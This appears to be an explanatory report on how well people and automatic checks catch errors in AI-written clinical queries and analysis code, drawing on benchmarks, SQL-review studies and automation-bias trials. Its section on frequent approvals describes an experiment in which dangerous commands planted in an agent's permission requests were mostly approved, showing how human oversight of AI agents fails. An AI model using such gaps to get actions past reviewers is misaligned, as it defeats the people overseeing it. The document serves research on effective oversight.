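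Similar errors have occurred in other studies. In *The epidemiology of errors in data capture, management, and analysis*, Baldridge, Bellinger and colleagues (2024) read 884 retraction notices from clinical and translational research, excluding papers retracted for gross misconduct. They found that 248 of the notices (28%) described problems with preparing or analysing data, including several reversed groups. Because the sample includes only retracted papers, it can't show how often analysts make such errors. Still, the findings suggest that matching human-written code is a weak standard for a language model, and that ordinary peer review, which rarely includes the code, is unreliable for checking either's work.

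### Fixing crashes leaves the silent errors

Wang, Danek and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Data Scientists in Biomedical Research?*, tested how well models write such code. They took 39 published studies with public patient data, mostly of cancer, and broke the analyses into 293 tasks, 128 in Python and 165 in R. Each task gives the model a question, a description of the tables and any code from earlier steps. Software then runs the model's program and tests the result. For a question about the number of patients, for example, it checks that the answer is exactly the right number.

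The six models were all from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On their first attempt at the Python tasks, they solved 40% to 80% of the easy ones, 15% to 40% of the medium ones and 5% to 15% of the hard ones. Current models would do much better. The finding about how the models corrected their own work is more lasting.

Wang and colleagues gave each failed program back to the model, along with any error messages, the test results and some intermediate values, and let it try again up to five times. Scores on the hard Python tasks rose to between 20% and 25%, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. The models were good at fixing crashes, such as those caused by references to columns that did not exist or wrong function arguments. But many of the repaired programs still gave a wrong answer, so programs that ran but failed the tests made up a larger share of the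 remaining errors.

Some invented numbers show what this means for a reviewer. Suppose a model writes 100 programs:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| After self-correction | 55 | 40 | 5 |

The model has improved from 40 correct programs to 55, but the number of programs that run and give wrong answers has also risen, from 30 to 40. The reviewer's job is to find those wrong answers, since nobody needs a reviewer to find a crash.

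Self-correction can also remove a useful warning. Suppose a model writes code that uses a column called `meld`, but the table, like the San Francisco team's, has two columns of MELD scores. The program crashes, the model picks one of the two columns, and the next version runs. A person who sees only the final program would not know that the model had to choose between them, so a good review screen would list the crashes and what the model changed after each one.

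The evaluation was easier than real work in one respect, because the models could see which tests they had failed. A hospital with a new question has no such tests, so its models can correct little except crashes. The evaluation also gives less evidence about mistakes in joins than about other mistakes, because Wang and colleagues supplied the join code where several tasks used the same joined table.

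### How far running is from being right

A more recent test puts numbers on the gap. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ClinLens*, gave AI agents 126 analysis tasks on hospital records from Boston, which included clinical notes, heart tracings, chest X-rays and heart ultrasounds as well as ordinary tables. An agent has to find the right records, link them, run the analysis, and hand in both an answer and the intermediate tables behind it. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol working through the company's Codex programming tool, got these scores:

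| Score | What it requires | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| Execution success | The run finishes and produces a submission that the system accepts | 86.4% |
| Final-answer accuracy | The final result matches the reference answer | 54.0% |
| Strict pass | The answer is right, and the intermediate tables also have the right patients, rows and format and pass further checks | 29.4% |

The gap between code that runs and code that is right is clearest in the tasks about single hospital admissions. All 32 runs finished but only 20 gave the right answer, so someone who trusted any program that ran would have accepted 12 wrong answers. Of the 20 correct runs, only 13 also passed every check on how the agent reached its answer.

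An answer can be right even when the analysis behind it is wrong. In ten other set-ups, which used smaller language models, only 83 of 194 correct answers came with a valid analysis. About half of the other 111 came from a single type of task, in which the agents usually named the right pattern of care but had used the wrong set of clinical events. Most of the rest were predictions that happened to be right for the patient although the predictive model was poor or failed a quality check. Zhu and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were lucky or whether the answer did not depend on the mistake. Either is a problem for a hospital that plans to run the same program every month, because the same mistake may produce a wrong answer on next month's data.

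The most common failure in the checks was linking records to the wrong hospital stay or examination. Some agents attached the same chest X-ray to several admissions, and in one type of task, 33 of 60 submissions contained duplicate stays. These errors resemble the prescription example, and they change who is in the analysis before any statistics are calculated.

More computing did not reliably improve results. With the same underlying model, GPT-5.6-Luna, the programming tool Claude Code got 21.3% of answers right, while a simple method that repairs its own errors got 15.0%. Claude Code processed about 16 times as much text, but both had a strict pass rate of 7.9%, meaning the same share of their analyses passed inspection.

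These scores don't predict performance on everyday audit questions, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose difficult tasks, many of them about the history of one named patient. They ran most tasks only once. No human data scientists attempted the same tasks, so nobody knows what a good analyst would score. The strict checks also require one fixed set of definitions and may fail an analysis that another expert would defend. These limitations don't account for the whole gap between how often the code ran and how often it was correct, but the exact size of that gap is specific to this test.

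### What happens when people work with the code

Wang and colleagues also built a platform where people could ask a model for code, run the code and have the model fix it. Five medical researchers with differing programming skills used it on tasks from three of the published studies. About 80% of the code they submitted came from the model. The median share was between 84% and 88% for easy tasks, but for hard tasks it was 96% in one study and 28% in another.

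The 80% figure does not show that participants checked the model's code and found most of it good. They submitted their code once it had passed all the tests that came with the task, so they did not have to judge for themselves whether it was right. Someone who read every line could have produced the same figure as someone who read none and kept pressing the button until the tests passed. The 20% that did not come from the model might include important corrections, or just changes to a chart label.

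The figure shows that people with limited programming skills will build on a model's code when they can, which is a reason to care about review. The researchers could have studied review itself by hiding the tests, asking participants to submit when they believed the code was correct, and counting the remaining errors.

Ifargan, Hafner and Kishony, in *Autonomous LLM-Driven Research* (2024), offer better evidence that human comments can improve an analysis. Their system, data-to-paper, uses older ChatGPT models to take a dataset through every step from a hypothesis to a finished manuscript. They gave it two files about coronavirus infections in healthcare workers, with different numbers of time intervals for each person. Without supervision, the system made serious mistakes, either joining the files or combining the time intervals wrongly. With about 15 short comments from a person, it produced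 a sound analysis.

Ifargan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they asked the system to compare many methods for predicting how deep to place a child's breathing tube. It failed in 90% of unsupervised runs, but three runs with a few human comments each, mostly on the code, all produced accurate papers. However, there were only a handful of supervised runs, and whoever wrote the comments may already have known where the system tended to fail. Ifargan and colleagues stress that the benefit depends strongly on the person's expertise, so a hospital manager who has never joined two database tables might have had nothing useful to add.

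### Reviewing a plan before the code

Clinicians who can't review code may still be able to review a plan in ordinary language. Wang and colleagues found some support for this in their 2024 tests. GPT-4o solved 56.6% of the tasks when given step-by-step instructions written by people, compared with 35.3% without them. This gain is larger than the 11 percentage points they report for self-correction. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of plans, since people writing instructions for tasks with known solutions could hardly avoid giving away part of the answer. In a hospital, the person asking the question may not know the right steps.

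In later work, published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2026, the same team had a model write the plan. BioDSA's *DSWizard* describes the system, which works in two phases. In the planning phase, the model explores the available tables, writes the analysis as a list of steps in ordinary language, adds quality checks, and revises the list until it is complete and unambiguous. In the second phase, it checks that the plan is feasible, turns it into Python code, and runs the code in a sandbox. On the 128 Python tasks, the results were:

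| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written hints in the prompt | 63% | 37% | 13% |
| PlanPrompt, a simpler planning method | 63% | 58% | 48% |
| DSWizard | 90% | 76% | 48% or 55% |

BioDSA gives two different figures for DSWizard on the hard tasks. If the lower one is correct, DSWizard did no better on those tasks than PlanPrompt. Either way, planning seems to help most when a task has many steps.

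A checkpoint would fit naturally between the two phases, when the plan is finished and the final code has not been written. But BioDSA's sample program goes from the request to the results with a single command and doesn't stop for approval. The scores therefore measure how much a plan helps the model, not how much it would help to have a person read the plan.

The request in that sample program is to group patients by their genetic mutations in whatever way makes survival differ most between the groups. A program that searches for such groups will find some even if the mutations have no effect on survival, because chance alone makes some groupings look better than others. If the plan then tests the difference on the same patients, the p-value will be far too small. A statistician reading the plan would immediately object and ask for a second set of patients to test the groups on, but someone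 reading the code could find every line correct.

Reviewing a plan cannot reveal a mistake made after the plan is written. The reasonable step "Link patients to their prescriptions and calculate the share admitted" describes both the correct program and the one that gives 67%. The survey of general practices had a correct written method, but its code was reversed. Approving a plan, like approving a model's paraphrase of a query, checks the code only if something ensures that the code follows the plan.

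### One approval for a whole study

Some newer agents ask users to approve even more at once. *Coding-Free and Privacy-Preserving Agentic Framework for Data-Driven Clinical Research* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes CARIS, a system that takes a clinician from a research topic to a draft paper. It helps write the research plan and the ethics board application, extracts the data, trains models that predict outcomes such as readmission to intensive care, and writes the report. The clinician works entirely by chat and sees only the outputs, not the patient data.

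CARIS instructs its language model to act as an independent researcher and outline the full approach, from the data source and the choice of patients to the analysis and the expected outputs, "before asking for confirmation". Seeing the full plan helps a clinician judge whether the parts fit together, which is hard when approvals arrive one at a time. But a single approval then covers dozens of decisions. The pause also depends on the model following its instructions, so it is not a checkpoint unless software enforces it.

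The same instructions tell the model to check the data for missing values before starting the analysis, but do not require it to do this before asking for approval. If it asks first, the clinician approves a plan without knowing how much data is missing.

CARIS's standard rules remove any column with more than half of its values missing and fill gaps in other numerical columns with the column's average. Suppose doctors measured lactate, which builds up in the blood in severe illness, in 60 of 100 patients and found an average of 4. They did not measure it in the other 40, who were less ill and would have averaged 1. The true average is 2.8, but filling the gaps gives all 40 of the healthier patients a value of 4, as if they were as ill as the rest. A clinician would understand the problem at once if the plan described this step, but might approve a plan that mentioned only "standard handling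 of missing values".

In Kim and colleagues' tests across three studies, experts asked for 19 revisions to the ethics documents, and about four in five of these concerned the study design and methods, the data analysis, or how to judge the results. These revisions tightened the definitions of outcomes and removed unsuitable analyses. When a language model checked the finished documents, two of the three still lacked statements on conflicts of interest and regulatory compliance. Kim and colleagues conclude that people can overlook things even when they review every draft. But these omissions were administrative, so they are weak evidence of how many analysis errors the experts missed.

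CARIS runs much of its analysis through ready-made tools, which programmers can test in advance. This is an advantage over a system that writes all its code from scratch, because the model mainly chooses the tool and its settings. But the model still writes the SQL that collects the data and can get a join wrong, and a user who sees only outputs cannot read the query to find the error.

### Plans, code and test outputs compared

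A reviewer can look at the plan, the code, or the outputs of tests run along the way, such as the number of patients left after each step. Each suits a different kind of reviewer:

| Reviewer reads | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Wrong denominator, unsuitable test, no allowance for patients who leave | Code that departs from the plan, defaults that the plan never mentions | Clinical knowledge and statistics |
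| Code | Averaging over the wrong rows, reversed groups, hidden defaults | Surprises in the data, such as duplicate records | Programming, and knowledge of the tables |
| Test outputs | Duplicated or lost patients, impossible values | Anything that nobody thought to test | Knowing what the numbers should be |

The code contains every step of the analysis, so a careful reader can in principle find most errors there, but the reader also needs to know the data. The two lines that turn 40% into 67% look ordinary to a programmer who believes that the prescription table has one row per patient.

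Test outputs need the least technical skill, and a screen could present them as a short list. For the faulty program it might read:

| Step | Rows | Different patients |
|---|---|---|
| Approved group | 100 | 100 |
| After adding prescriptions | 180 | 100 |
| Used to calculate the rate | 180 | 100 |

A clinician who has never written a program can see that a rate for 100 patients should not come from 180 rows. CARIS could list such totals without revealing any patient's record. The system's own software should do the counting, because a model that interprets a table incorrectly may write a test with the same error.

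Clinicians may still need statistical skill to interpret the output. Kim and colleagues' best model for predicting readmission to intensive care has a precision of 73%, a recall of 51% and an F1 score of 50%. That precision and recall would give an F1 of 60%, so the reported figures are probably averages of separate scores for patients who were and were not readmitted. A model that predicted "no readmission" for everybody would have an average recall of exactly 50%, because it would be right about everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The best model was therefore probably finding very few of the readmissions. It did rank patients by risk clearly better than chance, so a different cut-off might make it useful, but a clinician reassured by the 73% precision would not know to ask for one.

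For a simple count or percentage, a clinician could reasonably approve the plan and then check the list of totals, and an analyst would read the code only if a total looked wrong. A comparison between treatments needs more checking. In the JAMA trial, the plan was sound and the totals would have shown the right number of patients at every step, so someone had to check the line of code that named the groups against the original records.

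## How often reviewers catch the errors

A reviewer can read an error and still approve it. The manager checking the drugs budget may see "pertuzumab" on the screen and press Confirm, and an analyst may read the line that reverses two treatment groups without pausing. A checkpoint's value therefore depends on its catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that a reviewer rejects or corrects. None of the experiments below measured this rate for clinicians reviewing queries on patient records. The closest evidence comes from people who checked SQL about other subjects. Further evidence comes from doctors who received wrong advice and programmers who approved an AI agent's commands.

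### People who could read the SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, recruited 20 data analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and assigned them at random to two groups of ten. One group used a commercial product in which GPT-4o writes the SQL, and the other wrote SQL by hand in the editor of the database platform Snowflake. Both groups got the same 12 questions about books, world geography and US legislators and searched the same data.

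The product showed the SQL in an editor, waited for the user to press Run, and then ran exactly the text in the editor.

| | With generated SQL | Writing SQL by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 of 65 | 26 of 43 |

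People with generated SQL were 31% faster in Ipeirotis and Zheng's main estimate, which accounts for differences between the questions. The difference in accuracy is less certain (p = 0.08). With so few people, the data are consistent with anything from a 39-percentage-point loss in accuracy to a two-point gain. The product timed out on 11 of the 12 questions for one participant, and excluding that session, accuracy was 50% with generated SQL and 64% without it. The experiment doesn't establish that generated SQL makes people less accurate, but people who could read every line of it and had to press a button before it ran still got about half the answers wrong.

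Of the 65 wrong answers in the group with generated SQL, 34 were silent errors. One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted Abigail Adams, Ansel Adams and Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. The number 39 looks plausible, and the only clue in the SQL was a pair of percent signs, which stand for any text before and after "Adam". A list of the matching names would have made the mistake obvious.

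Ipeirotis and Zheng also checked whether people sounded surer when they were right. They had usable recordings of 11 participants, only four of them from the group with generated SQL. Those four got 57% of tasks right when they had said something satisfied along the way, such as "looks good", and 38% when they had not, a gap that could easily be chance. For participants writing by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was more informative. Participants with generated SQL got 31% of tasks right when they voiced confusion and 67% when they did not. A hospital might therefore learn more by letting reviewers say they are unsure than by asking them to confirm.

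The experiment cannot show how often reviewers caught errors, because nobody recorded the SQL that the model first wrote. Reviewers improved on those first versions if 30% of them were correct, but made them worse if 60% were. Every question also came with a hint that named the columns to use, which removed much of the ambiguity that clinical questions have. One hint confused people by telling them to match "Adam" exactly when the reference answer included Adam-Troy Castro. Participants received $100 whether or not their answers were right, and none was working as a clinician. A current model would write fewer wrong queries than GPT-4o did, though the remaining errors may be harder to see.

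### Finding an error and fixing it

Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, made the starting point certain by showing people only wrong queries. They asked 26 people at a US university, from beginners to experienced SQL users, to fix as many as they could in 45 minutes. For some queries, participants simply edited the SQL. For others they had one of three tools:

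- DIY explains the query step by step and has menus for replacing a wrong table, column or value.
- SQLVis draws the query as a diagram.
- MISP is a chatbot that asks multiple-choice questions about the parts it is unsure of.

None of the tools made a detectable difference to how often people repaired the queries. The success rate was 55% when people edited the SQL directly, 56% with DIY, 60% with SQLVis and 53% with MISP (p = 0.82). Difficulty mattered far more, with success rates of 73% on easy queries and 30% on hard ones.

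The 56% repair rate does not measure how often people catch errors, because someone can notice an error without knowing how to fix it, and at a checkpoint that person could simply reject the query. Participants rated DIY as better for finding errors than for repairing them, because its menus could replace a wrong name but could not add a missing condition. However, the participants had come to fix errors, whereas a clinician at a checkpoint does not know whether the query contains one.

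A year later, three of the same researchers reported much better results with a tool of their own in *SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024). The tool, also called SQLucid, uses fixed software to translate each part of the SQL into a numbered step in English. The user can click on a step to see the rows it produces. If the user retypes a step to correct it, a model rewrites only that part of the query. Thirty university students, half of whom had never used SQL, tried SQLucid, DIY and MISP, with ten minutes for eight tasks on each tool.

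| | SQLucid | DIY | MISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| First query correct | 48% | 48% | 51% |
| Completed tasks correct in the end | 85% | 67% | 56% |
| Wrong first queries repaired (rough estimate) | 71% | 37% | 10% |
| Users' average confidence, out of 7 | 6.4 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

The third row is calculated from the two above it. With SQLucid, for example, accuracy rose by 37 percentage points out of a possible 52, or 71%. This assumes that nobody made a correct query wrong and that the completed tasks were no easier than the rest. If people mostly completed the easier tasks, as seems likely, the true shares are lower.

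The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Ning and colleagues compared the tools with direct editing of the SQL. Tian and colleagues did not include direct editing. They compared SQLucid with DIY and MISP, neither of which had beaten direct editing in the earlier study. SQLucid may well be better than those two tools without being better than a plain editor used by someone who knows SQL.

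SQLucid also lets users add, delete or rewrite any step, while DIY's menus only swap one name or value for another. Ning's participants could get around that limit by editing the SQL themselves. In a follow-up with eight people, Tian and colleagues switched off SQLucid's highlighting and intermediate results, and accuracy fell only from 84% to 82%. The editable explanation therefore probably accounts for most of SQLucid's advantage.

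The way Ning and colleagues counted tasks may also have hidden a benefit of the tools. They recorded a task as direct editing when the participant ignored the tool on offer. Experts ignored DIY and SQLVis about half the time and other participants seldom did, so experts' work is overrepresented in the direct-editing results.

The most encouraging finding for clinicians is that people who had never used SQL did almost as well with SQLucid as experts, with 5.4 of eight tasks correct compared with 5.9. But users were very confident, and 15% of the answers they considered finished were wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy when people checked the work of AI agents. With a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt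 surer of their judgement, but the screen had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Hospital staff would therefore probably say that a review screen makes them more confident whether or not it works.

### Wrong advice from a model

A reviewer who understands the query must also be willing to disagree with a system that is usually right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Researchers have studied this bias more in doctors making diagnoses than in people reading queries.

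*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations offered to half of the physicians. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

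Only half of the cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice the average. However, the comparison group received correct advice instead of no advice, so part of the gap may reflect the help that group got rather than physicians abandoning a diagnosis they would have reached alone.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions affected very experienced radiologists less, and their figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A query assistant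 that performs well in its first weeks could gain reviewers' trust in the same way.

Explanations do not reliably help people resist bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, showing physicians the model's reasoning did not reduce the influence of a biased answer either, although the estimates are very imprecise.

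Apparent evidence may make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw a model's answer with its sources and decided whether to change their own. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 decisions, though, the physician had initially been right and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 of these decisions where they found that no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought one did.

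The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supporting sources at random. Physicians who already found the model convincing may have been more inclined to see support in the sources it cited. Still, the result matters for review screens that show a reason for each choice. The description "pertuzumab, a breast cancer drug" helps a pharmacist spot the wrong match, but "PERT is short for pertuzumab" might lead the pharmacist to accept it.

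These studies give good reason to expect some deference at a checkpoint, but they don't show how much. The doctors were judging diagnoses, which is their own field. A clinician checking a join or a date limit knows much less about the subject and may defer more. But clinicians who asked the question themselves have an advantage over doctors judging a written case, because they know what they meant. For example, the pharmacist knew that PERT meant digestive enzymes before the assistant answered.

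### Rare errors and frequent approvals

Half of the recommendations shown to one group in the Pakistan trial were wrong, as were nearly a third of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Reviewers will see errors much less often as query assistants improve, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which the share of targets people missed was four times as high when 1% of the bags contained a target as when 50% did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) analyses this pattern across many experiments as a shift in people's criterion, the amount of evidence they need before they report a target.

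Trained professionals can still show the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no such effect, even in novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

The fourfold figure does not carry over to queries, because reading a query is very different from scanning an image for a few seconds. A shift in criterion might carry over, since someone who has approved thirty correct queries in a row probably needs a stronger reason to stop at the next one. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom described the change: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

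They then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a silent defect that passed the available checks. People readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident. Many did check the code, but with generic checks that could not have revealed the defect. For the Adam query, a generic check would be running it again and getting 39 a second time, while a useful check would be looking for Douglas Adams among the results.

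Reviewers also catch fewer errors when they are asked for approval often. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before each command it runs. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent on programming tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

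Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. That check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so an analyst whose name will be on the report would probably take more care. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and a wrong query is harder to spot because it usually looks like a correct one.

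In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Many of those rejections may come from users who changed their minds or wanted something slightly different, but people still seem to engage more with an occasional proposal about the whole approach than with a stream of small requests. A hospital would probably do better to have reviewers confirm once how the system has interpreted the question than to ask for their approval every time the model opens a table.

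Attempts to keep people alert have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes to visual search tasks, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. The only change that helped people detect rare targets was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. This also made people report more targets that were not there. For breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting extra cases with known targets was no better than having two people screen.

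### What an approval is worth

A simple formula shows how these rates combine. Let *e* be the share of the model's queries that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *f* the false rejection rate, meaning the share of correct queries that the reviewer rejects. The share of approved queries that are wrong is then

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

The fraction is the number of wrong queries the reviewer approved divided by the number of all the queries the reviewer approved, both wrong and correct.

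Suppose a model writes 1,000 queries and 300 are wrong (*e* = 0.30). A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% stops 180 of them and approves 120. If the reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 700 correct queries, 665 get through. Of the 785 approved queries, 120 (about 15%) are wrong. If a better model gets only 50 queries wrong (*e* = 0.05), the same reviewer approves 20 wrong queries and about 902 correct ones, so about 2% of the approved queries are wrong.

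The share falls from 15% to 2% even though the reviewer is no better. Anyone who hears that "a clinician confirmed the query" therefore also needs to know how often the model is wrong on questions of that kind. The table shows what happens at other catch rates, with *f* still at 5%:

| Catch rate | Wrong among approved, if 30% of queries are wrong | Wrong among approved, if 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
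| 20% | 27% | 4% |
| 60% | 15% | 2% |
| 90% | 4% | 0.6% |

If reviewers pay less attention because errors become rarer, part of the benefit of a better model is lost. A fall in the catch rate from 60% to 20% would double the share of wrong approvals in the right-hand column, from 2% to 4%. That would still be far below 15%, so a hospital should not keep a worse model just to keep its reviewers attentive.

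The formula can also be written in terms of odds. If 30% of queries are wrong, the odds that a query is wrong are 30 to 70. Approval multiplies those odds by (1 − *c*)/(1 − *f*), which for this reviewer is 0.40/0.95, or 0.42. If *c* and *f* are equal, the multiplier is 1 and approval leaves the odds unchanged. This is the case for a reviewer who rejects one query in ten at random. Such a reviewer looks conscientious in a log of decisions, so a hospital cannot judge a checkpoint by how often reviewers reject queries.

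False rejections can also make a reviewer less attentive. With the better model, the reviewer correctly rejects 30 queries and wrongly rejects about 48. After seeing that most of these rejections were wrong, the reviewer may reasonably start to accept doubtful queries, and will then catch a smaller share of the errors.

The formula treats every rejected query as discarded. In practice, the reviewer would often correct it or send it back, and the repaired query would then be approved. If the reviewer repaired all 180 of the wrong queries caught in the first example, 120 of the 965 approved queries would be wrong, or about 12%. A single catch rate also hides differences between types of error. Reviewers probably catch a wrong drug name much more often than a code missing from a list.

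A hospital could measure its own catch rate by planting queries that are known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch, as Ipeirotis and Zheng propose for future research. It would need quite a lot of planted queries, and would have to keep the numbers they produce out of any real report. If reviewers caught 30 out of 50, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%. With a model that is wrong 30% of the time, between 11% and 20% of approved queries would be wrong.

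### Three checkpoints and one misreading

When a system asks a person to confirm the codes, the conditions and the analysis code, the reviewer may have up to three chances to catch each error. The miss rates at the three checkpoints can be multiplied only if every error is visible at all three, and if missing an error at one makes the reviewer no more likely to miss it at the next. Under those conditions, a reviewer who misses 40% of errors at each checkpoint would let only 6.4% through (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

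Many errors are visible at only one checkpoint. Suppose the general practitioner in Nottinghamshire asks what share of patients with new hypertension have had a blood test, and the model takes "new" to mean any diagnosis recorded in the last 12 months. The list of hypertension codes is correct, so the error isn't visible at the first checkpoint. The conditions then show "hypertension diagnosis in the last 12 months", which the doctor may well read as a description of new cases. The analysis code that follows correctly calculates the share, but for the wrong group of patients. The doctor had only one real chance to notice the error, so the risk of missing it is 40%.

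Other errors appear at every checkpoint, and the same person misses them each time for the same reason. A budget manager who doesn't know what PERT means could approve pertuzumab by mistake in the list of terms, then again in the conditions and in the title of a chart. The later screens may even look more convincing because they match what the manager has already accepted.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through long tasks, distinguishes two ways an early error spreads. In contamination, the system stores a wrong result and reuses it. In a cascade, one error influences several later events. The wrong drug code spreads in both ways, since the system stores it in the query and every later step depends on it.

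The correct calculation multiplies the chance of missing the error at the first checkpoint by the chance of missing it at the second *given that the reviewer missed it at the first*, and so on:

| Situation | Calculation | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each check is independent | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 | 6.4% |
| After one miss, the reviewer usually misses again | 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 32% |
| After one miss, the reviewer always misses again | 0.4 × 1 × 1 | 40% |

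Checkpoints can miss the same errors even when the reviewer is careful and alert. Suppose a reviewer can recognize 60 out of 100 errors but lacks the knowledge to recognize the other 40. Each of three checkpoints, tested separately, would catch 60% of the errors. All three together would also catch 60%, because the reviewer would still lack the same knowledge at each checkpoint, such as what the abbreviation PERT stands for.

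Extra checkpoints can even slightly increase the share of approved queries that are wrong. Suppose the model gets 30% of queries wrong and the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of the correct ones at each of three checkpoints, so that 86% of the correct queries pass all three. If the reviewer's misses were independent across checkpoints, about 3% of the approved queries would be wrong. If every error that passes the first checkpoint also passes the others, the figure is about 17%, compared with 15% for a single checkpoint. In that case, the two added checkpoints remove only correct queries, and the extra requests also tire the reviewer.

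A second reviewer helps most if that person knows something the first does not. The pharmacist would catch the error that the budget manager misses at every screen, but a second budget manager probably would not. Seeing "approved by Dr Smith" or a query that already looks finished encourages the second reviewer to agree. It would be better to first give that person only the original question and ask for a sentence or two on which patients belong in the group. If the reviewer writes "patients never diagnosed with hypertension before July 2025" and the query includes someone diagnosed in 2019, the misreading is easy to see.

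## What automatic checks can settle and what they leave to people

A second reviewer can be software, which can test every query in moments and is as thorough on the thousandth as on the first. An automatic check is a test that software runs without a person, comparing the query with fixed rules or with a second language model's reading of the question. It cannot compare the query with what the user meant, because the software has only the user's words.

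Automatic checks fall into four kinds. For each kind, the last column below shows a wrong query it could miss for the question about diabetes patients on metformin.

| Kind of check | What it does | A wrong query it could let through |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on permission | Block actions such as deleting records or reading a forbidden table | One that counts patients on the wrong drug |
| Rules of the data model | Test whether the SQL uses tables, columns and codes as the database's designers intended | One that counts patients on any drug |
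| Second-model review | Asks another model whether the SQL fits the question | One with a three-month window when the user meant twelve |
| Abstention | Refuses a question that the system is unlikely to answer correctly | One based on a confident misreading |

AskBeacon's scan for harmful code belongs in the first row.

### A query for metformin that never mentions metformin

FastSSV (Fast Semantic Static Validator) applies rules of the data model to queries on OMOP databases. It comes from the team behind FastOMOP, the system of Moeller-Grell and colleagues. The software breaks a query into its parts and looks for patterns that are valid SQL but misuse OMOP. It needs no connection to the database. Slides from OHDSI put the number of rules at 155 and demonstrate them on a request to find patients with type 2 diabetes on metformin, in a database of 27 patients. A language model writes this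 query, in which only the short names for the tables differ from the slides:

```sql
SELECT diagnosis.person_id
FROM condition_occurrence AS diagnosis
JOIN drug_exposure AS drug
  ON diagnosis.person_id = drug.person_id
WHERE diagnosis.condition_source_concept_id = 201826
  AND diagnosis.condition_start_date >= '2015-01-01';
```

The model then reports 13 patients with diabetes, 11 of them currently on metformin. The numbers look reasonable, and the query runs without an error. Line by line, it does the following:

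| Part of the query | What it does | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `SELECT diagnosis.person_id` | Lists a patient number for every matching row | Without DISTINCT, the same patient can appear many times |
| `FROM condition_occurrence ...` | Starts from the table of diagnoses | Nothing |
| `JOIN drug_exposure ... ON ...` | Pairs each diagnosis with each drug record of the same patient | Any drug counts, from any date |
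| `WHERE diagnosis.condition_source_concept_id = 201826` | Keeps diagnoses whose original code has this number | It searches the wrong column |
| `AND diagnosis.condition_start_date >= '2015-01-01'` | Keeps diagnoses from 2015 onwards | The user asked for no such limit, and nothing ties it to the patient's observation period |

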